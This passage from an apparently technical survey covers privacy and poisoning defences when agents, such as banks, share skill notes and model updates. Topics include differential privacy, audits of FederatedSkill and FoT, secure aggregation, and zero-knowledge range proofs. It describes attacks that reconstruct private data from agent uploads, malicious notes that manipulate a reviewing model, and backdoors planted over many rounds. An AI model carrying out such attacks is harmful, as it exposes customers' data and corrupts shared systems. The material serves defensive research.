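The choice of model affected leakage more than the layout did, but the attacker's distance from the private document also had a strong effect. In a chain of six Llama agents with the document at one end, an attacker in the next position obtained 21.8 percent of the private details, compared with 6.4 percent from three steps away and 1.3 percent from the far end. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds. Dates and places leaked most often, while official identity numbers almost never did.

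Every reader of a shared store is one step away from every contributor, so private data loses the protection that more steps between them would provide. The store's advantage over live conversation is that a contributor can check an entry before anyone else sees it.

### Deciding what leaves the bank

The simplest precaution is to upload a general lesson, without names or account numbers, and keep the record of the task private. This protection is limited, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone. A note about "a shipping company that registered in March and changed directors twice" contains no name, but a competitor may recognize the company.

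The minimum number of supporting cases in *Federated Agent Optimization* guards against this. A bank uploads a pattern $z$ only if

$$|\{e \in D : e \text{ shows } z\}| \geq n_{\min}$$

where $D$ is the bank's set of cases. Suppose the minimum is ten and a bank's agent drafts three notes. The advice on transliteration has 140 supporting cases, so the bank uploads it. The note about the missing second surname has 12, so it passes too. A note that shipping companies owned through a certain foundation need human review has nine, and the bank holds it back.

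However, the number of applications can mislead. If one family made all 12 applications behind the surname note, the note describes one household. The bank should instead count separate customers, or even separate households.

Releasing a note once it meets the threshold can also reveal the case that crossed it. Suppose a tenth shipping company applies in April, and the held-back note appears in May. A competitor that knows the minimum and knows that only one shipping company applied in April can conclude from the timing that the foundation owns that company, even though the note contains nothing about it.

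Access controls reduce the number of people who can try such attacks. They work best when the store filters records before retrieval, because an agent cannot repeat a record it never received. Telling the agent to keep a record secret gives much weaker protection.

Readers also reveal information when they look up entries. A bank that searches for rules about one country's registry probably has an applicant from there. *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) describes a way to hide such searches by keeping copies of a knowledge base with two operators that do not cooperate. The reader sends each operator a random-looking selection of entries, and the two selections differ only in the entry the reader wants. Each operator combines its selected entries into one string of bits. When the reader combines the two strings, everything cancels except the wanted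 entry. With only one operator, the reader can mix the real query with random ones, which takes less communication but gives weaker protection.

### Differential privacy for a written note

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what others see. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

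$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 148, which is a very weak guarantee. $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed this limit. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever method it uses.

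A fixed support threshold fails this test. With nine cases the shipping note never appears, and with ten it always does, so no finite factor connects the two probabilities. The bank can fix this by adding random noise to the count before comparing it with the threshold. With Laplace noise and $\varepsilon = 1$, the chance of publishing is

$$\tfrac12 e^{-1} \approx 0.18 \text{ with nine cases}, \qquad \tfrac12 = 0.5 \text{ with ten}$$

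The ratio is 2.7, the maximum the definition allows. A note supported by only one case is published about once in 16,000 attempts. The drawback is that the bank sometimes withholds a well-supported note or publishes one with support just below the threshold. Each new decision about the same note also adds to the total privacy loss.

This protects the decision to publish, but not the wording. If an agent wrote the note from customer files, a name or an unusual detail could still appear in it. The note would be differentially private only if the bank were almost as likely to write the same words if any one customer had never applied. A note that quotes a customer's name fails this test, because the bank would hardly ever write that name without the customer's file.

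One way to meet the requirement resembles RobustRAG's method of combining answers. The bank divides its customers into many groups and has a model propose the next word of the note separately from each group's records. It counts the proposals as votes, adds noise to the counts, and writes the winning word. Each customer can affect only one group's vote, but every word weakens the privacy guarantee. Adding up $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per word gives $\varepsilon = 4$ for a 40-word note, which means one customer's records could change the probability of a given note by a factor of up to about 55. More careful accounting can lower this total, but long, detailed notes remain much harder to protect than numbers in typed fields.

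What counts as one record also limits the guarantee. If a record is one customer's data, the guarantee does not hide the bank's own procedures, because a skill that describes them would look the same if any one customer's data were removed. The bank has to decide separately what to share about its trade secrets.

### What the audits found

Yang and colleagues searched the literature up to late September 2026 and found that systems for exchanging text or rules did not apply formal privacy mechanisms. Two of these systems, FederatedSkill and Federation over Text (FoT), instead audited what their agents uploaded.

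In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each agent turns its experience into a change to its skill library and uploads only that change. The agent is told to leave out task-specific values and identifiers. The coordinator then sends each contributor a personalised update. Yang, Yao and colleagues had a language model list 1,123 sensitive details from the original task records, then checked whether other texts revealed them. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared word for word or if two judge models agreed that the text revealed it.

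| Text searched | Sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of the task record | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Skill change sent to the coordinator | 5.1% |
| Skill library after the last round | 3.1% |
| Personalised update sent to a contributor | 0.09% |
| Skill change from an unrelated task | 0.09% |

The instructions to generalise helped, since an ordinary summary leaked ten times as much as a skill change. The 0.09 percent figure, or one detail, applies only to the personalised updates. The coordinator received about 57 details, and the accumulated libraries contained about 35. But the public task descriptions alone revealed more than a fifth of the supposedly sensitive details, so many of them were not very secret.

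The researchers also had a model try to reconstruct the original task from a skill change. Its reconstructions had a similarity of 0.53 to the real task, compared with 0.36 when it worked from an unrelated change and 0.80 when it worked from an ordinary summary. The changes do reveal something about the task, since 0.53 is about 40 percent of the way from 0.36 to 0.80, although the paper describes it as close to 0.36.

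In a further test, the researchers planted six invented personal details in nine task records. None appeared in the resulting skill changes across 54 checks. Even if the checks were independent, a true leak rate of about 5 percent would produce this result one time in 20. The details were also irrelevant to the task, so there was little reason to include them in a skill change. A harder test would plant a detail that the lesson depends on, such as a name in a lesson about its unusual spelling.

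FoT agents upload short explanations of how they solved a problem, and a server combines these into a library of general advice. In *Federation over Text*, Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) attacked the uploads from 23 everyday office tasks. Their attacker, built on Gemini-3.6-Flash, tried over three rounds to reconstruct everything the agent had received, including any documents. They ran the same attack on other methods of sharing experience.

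| What the attacker received | Word overlap with the original (F1) | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 67.8% | 26 |
| ExpeL | 59.3% | 8 |
| CORAL | 56.8% | 0 |
| FederatedSkill | 20.3% | 11 |
| FoT | 16.4% | 0 |
| HyperAgents | 8.7% | 0 |

HyperAgents and FoT revealed the least, but FederatedSkill's result is more important for judging audits. Its own audit found no leaks of the planted details, but a different attack on different tasks recovered 11 personal details. Systems can also rank differently on how much original wording an attacker recovers and how many personal details. The attacker recovered much of the wording from CORAL but no personal details, while FederatedSkill gave up several personal details and little of the wording. Both teams tested their own systems, and Yao and colleagues note that their results do not establish a general privacy guarantee.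 One FoT upload still disclosed file names that showed the task was about a blog post on AI.

An audit can count only the private data that its search method detects. In *Federation over Harness* (2026), a search for fixed patterns found 310 pieces of identity information in raw task records, and a language model then found 16 that the patterns had missed. Neither method found any in the shared reflections, but both could have missed details that only someone who knew the customer would recognise.

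A fair audit should also subtract what an attacker could have guessed without the updates. *Federated Agent Optimization* defines leakage under a given threat as the success rate of the best attack with the uploads minus that of the best attack without them. If a competitor can identify 60 percent of a bank's applicants from public filings and 75 percent after reading its notes, the notes account for 15 percentage points. This number depends on which attacks the auditor tries, whereas a differential privacy guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. A bank cannot recall a note after other banks have copied it, so an attacker with a better model next year can attack text that passed this year's audit.

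## Checking updates that must stay hidden

A bank can limit what its updates reveal by hiding each one from the coordinator, which then learns only the total. But nearly every check described so far needs the individual updates. Krum compares them with each other, FLTrust measures their direction, and a skill scanner reads them. Yang and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem for federations of agents.

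### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is the usual way to hide numerical updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed it for phones that train a shared model (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, 2017). Suppose banks A, B and C want to add up their changes to one weight, which are 4, 5 and 6. They do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, so totals wrap around to stay between 0 and 999.

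1. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number. A and B agree on 370, A and C on 810, and B and C on 220.
2. In each pair, one bank adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. The banks send the results to the coordinator, which adds them up. Every secret number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel.

| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
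| A | 4 | +370 +810 | 184 |
| B | 5 | −370 +220 | 855 |
| C | 6 | −810 −220 | 976 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 2,015, which wraps to 15 |

Suppose C attacks by using 300 in place of 6. It sends 270 instead of 976, and both look like random numbers. The total rises to 309, and the average rises from 5 to 103. The coordinator may find that total suspicious, but it can't tell which bank is responsible. If C made a smaller change every round, the coordinator might not notice.

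The full protocol also handles contributors that disconnect. If C disconnected after agreeing on its masks, A's 810 and B's 220 would remain in the total. To prevent this, each contributor gives the others shares of its secrets in advance, and those still connected return enough shares to rebuild the missing masks. A dishonest coordinator could abuse this by pretending that C had disconnected, removing C's masks and reading its update. As *FederBoost* (2020) explains, contributors prevent this by each adding a second mask of their own. The others will help to remove either C's shared masks or its own mask, but never both. *FederBoost* greatly simplifies the protocol by assuming that its participants are large organisations that stay connected, an assumption that would also suit banks.

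Twenty banks need only 190 shared masks, but 1,000 phones would need 499,500. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each contributor shares masks with only a few neighbours. The server's workload then grows roughly in proportion to the number of contributors instead of its square.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A contributor can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, which hides the update's numbers but prevents the contributor from changing them later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the coordinator verify that the committed numbers have some property without learning anything else about them.

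*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce a limit on either the length of an update or the size of each entry. Its length proof also shows that every entry is small, because otherwise a large update could pass when the numbers wrap around. In the example with modulus 1,000, an entry of 100 has a square of 10,000, which wraps to 0, so the update could appear to have length 0.

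The limit stopped the simplest attacks, such as one in which a single attacker could plant a backdoor in a digit-recognition model in one round by multiplying its update by 30. But attackers who took part in every round could still plant backdoors for rare inputs. One attack taught the model to read European-style sevens as ones, and it worked half the time after 75 rounds. A similar attack on ordinary sevens never worked even 10 percent of the time. Honest contributors have few examples of the rare inputs, so their updates do little to correct the model.

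The coordinator also has to choose the limit without seeing how large honest updates are. In RoFL, contributors report the lengths of their updates, and the coordinator sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. This is reliable as long as fewer than half of the contributors lie.

Creating the proofs for 262,000 weights took 154 seconds on a fast machine. Lycklama and colleagues cut this to 9 seconds by having the coordinator check a random sample of the weights after the contributor has committed to all of them. They assume that a successful attack must push at least 0.5 percent of the weights over the limit. At their settings, a sample of about 1.4 percent catches such an attack almost every time, but it would miss a single oversized weight about 99 times in 100.

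A contributor who cheats with its masks can force RoFL to abandon the round, so one saboteur could keep stopping the training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this. Each contributor encrypts its update with a short key, so that the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the updates. The coordinator checks the proofs, then a committee of contributors adds up the keys of those who passed. Attackers can still misreport their numbers within the permitted range. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol.

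*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of checks and protects privacy even from a dishonest coordinator. Each contributor splits its update into shares and sends one to every other contributor. The others jointly verify a proof about the shares, and the coordinator can work out the right verdict even if some of them lie. Each contributor then adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the coordinator uses these sums to reconstruct only the total. The check can be any calculation on a single update with public settings, such as its similarity to an update trained on clean public data. Fewer than a third of contributors may be malicious, so a group of 20 banks could tolerate five malicious members.

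| System | Contributors | Numbers per update | Time per round | Data per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues, sampled check | 48 | 273,000 | 131 s, including training | About 51 MB |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | 100 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13 MB |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |
| Ma and colleagues | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 37 s | 0.17 MB |
| Ma and colleagues | 1,000 | About 16,000 | Up to 55 s | 0.66 MB |

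The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Secure aggregation without any proofs took 21 seconds in the setting of the first row. Armadillo's times are simulated and consist mostly of waiting for slow contributors. An earlier system with the same guarantees needed at least 203 to 341 seconds.

All of these updates are small by the standards of language models. EIFFeL had to compress an image model's 273,000 weights into 10,000 numbers, which lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. The 76-megabyte adapters mentioned earlier would contain about 20 to 40 million numbers, over a thousand times as many as in Armadillo's largest test. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from their system's scope.

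According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), a contributor can prove that it carried out a training step correctly, as well as proving the size of its update. But a bank could pass this check by training correctly on invented cases.

### Robust rules on hidden updates

Krum and the median need to compare contributors' updates with each other, which a proof about one update cannot do. Contributors can instead compute these rules jointly on encrypted or divided data, but sorting and comparing then take much more computation. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), this is because a private computation comparing two numbers has to go through every digit. An ordinary program can stop at the first digit that differs, but stopping early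 in a private computation would reveal something about the numbers.

BREA, an older system, runs Multi-Krum in this way. With 250 contributors, it took 18.5 times as long per round as EIFFeL, which took 10.4 seconds. BREA also reveals the distance between every pair of updates, which competitors could use to infer that certain banks have similar customers.

*SLVR* (2025) runs two checks on hidden updates. One compares each update's length with a multiple of the median length. The system calculates the lengths itself, so contributors cannot misreport them. The other check measures how much an update changes the model's accuracy on other contributors' validation data. A backdoor could pass both, since nobody else's data would contain the trigger.

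Lesaignoux and colleagues deal with a different problem, a coordinator that might apply the rule dishonestly. Their coordinator sees every update, removes those that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest, and publishes a proof that it followed the agreed rule. Producing and checking the proofs takes minutes, and attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4 percent on average. The researchers did not try to hide updates from the coordinator because they considered all three goals together too much for one paper.

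### Group totals and trusted hardware

The coordinator can do less work by unmasking totals for small groups and comparing those. Suppose 20 banks are randomly split into four groups of five, honest updates are about 5, and one attacker sends 300. Three groups have totals near 25, and the attacker's group has a total near 320. The coordinator can discard that group, along with its four honest updates. This method requires no proofs and uses 40 shared masks instead of 190.

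However, the coordinator learns nothing certain about any single bank. Attackers can also make larger changes without standing out, because if honest updates vary independently, the total of five updates varies about 2.2 times as much as a single update. Four attackers, one in each group, could spoil all four groups. Changing the groups each round spreads the losses more fairly but can expose individual updates. If the total for A, B and C is 15 in one round and the total for A and B is 9 in the next, C's update was probably about 6. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which a server inferred private data by observing totals over many rounds.

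The coordinator could also run its checks inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents hidden from the machine's operator. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Banks check the statement, then encrypt their updates so that only that program can read them. SEAR, one of the systems Lesaignoux and colleagues list, takes this approach. The program decrypts the updates inside the hardware, so it can sort and compare them without the extra computation needed to work on encrypted data.

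The signed statement shows that the agreed program ran, but it doesn't protect against attacks the program would miss. The banks must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and an operator with physical access may be able to infer secrets from the chip's timing or memory use.

### Counts, votes and text

Some of what agents share, such as the counts behind a tool's success rate, can go through secure aggregation unchanged, but these counts would still need a range proof. Suppose 19 honest banks each report 100 calls with 90 successes, and an attacker reports 500 calls that all failed. The tool's success rate falls from 90 to 71 percent. If a proof limits every bank to 100 calls, the rate falls only to 85.5 percent, but an honest bank with more than 100 calls can't report them all. No proof about the numbers can show that the reported calls took place.

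The typed records of Chakraborty and colleagues already declare a range for each numeric field. Their coordinator checks the fields by reading them, so if masks hid the values, a range proof would have to replace that check.

Votes can also be added up if the options are fixed. Suppose banks vote on whether an account locks after three, four or five wrong codes. A bank that votes for four would send the masked list (0, 1, 0). It would have to prove that each entry $x$ satisfies $x(x-1)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the entries add up to 1. EIFFeL can check such conditions. But the coordinator must know the options beforehand, so a bank could not report a rule this way if nobody else had thought of it.

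Free text cannot be added up, so a person or program has to read it to judge its meaning. A language model running inside trusted hardware could review and merge notes without the coordinator seeing them. The signed statement would show the banks which model and instructions were in use. The model would have to fit inside the hardware, which rules out sending the notes to an outside provider. A malicious note could still manipulate the model, and the merged text could repeat a customer's details.

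The recipients could also check the notes themselves. Banks would encrypt their notes so that the coordinator could pass them on but not read them, and every recipient would test them on its own held-out tasks. However, this would show the text to every competitor. Each bank would also repeat the same work, and a small bank may not have enough past cases for a meaningful test.

A third approach is to share only test scores. Yang and colleagues describe a scheme for reward functions in which the coordinator proposes several ways to judge an agent's work. Each bank applies them to its past cases and returns only how closely each one's ratings correlate with the real outcomes. The coordinator then picks the candidate whose correlations have the highest total. Banks could test a proposed note the same way, with each reporting only how much the note helped.

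Scores suit secure aggregation because they have a fixed range. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so one dishonest bank among 20 can change the average by at most 0.1. Secure aggregation protects the cases used for testing, but the candidates have to be readable, so a bank that writes one still reveals whatever its text contains.

### Anonymous but accountable contributors

Secure aggregation hides what contributors send but not who they are. In Armadillo, for example, contributors have registered keys and sign their public messages. When updates are text, the contributor's identity can be the sensitive part, as with a signed note about one country's registry.

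Anonymous notes would avoid this, but provenance, protection against Sybil attacks and contribution scores all depend on recognising the author. Scoring can even reveal an update that the masks are meant to hide. In the example with three banks, the coordinator needs the total without C, which is 9, to calculate C's leave-one-out value. Subtracting 9 from the full total of 15 reveals C's update, 6.

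Cryptography can let a coordinator count how many banks endorse an entry without learning which banks they are. A licensing authority could give each bank a secret credential. To endorse an entry, a bank would prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which one, and attach a tag calculated from the credential and the entry. If it endorsed the same entry twice, the tags would match and the coordinator would count only one. Its tags on different entries would not match, so nobody could use them to tell that the same bank had endorsed both.

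Because notes from the same bank cannot be linked, a bank also cannot build a reputation, and finding one poisoned note does not help the coordinator find others by the same author. Giving each bank a lasting pseudonym would solve both problems, but a few notes about unusual customers could be enough to identify the bank, which would reveal it as the author of every other note under that pseudonym. Alternatively, the authority could keep a sealed record of which bank is behind each entry, but members would have to trust it to open the record only when there was evidence of harm.
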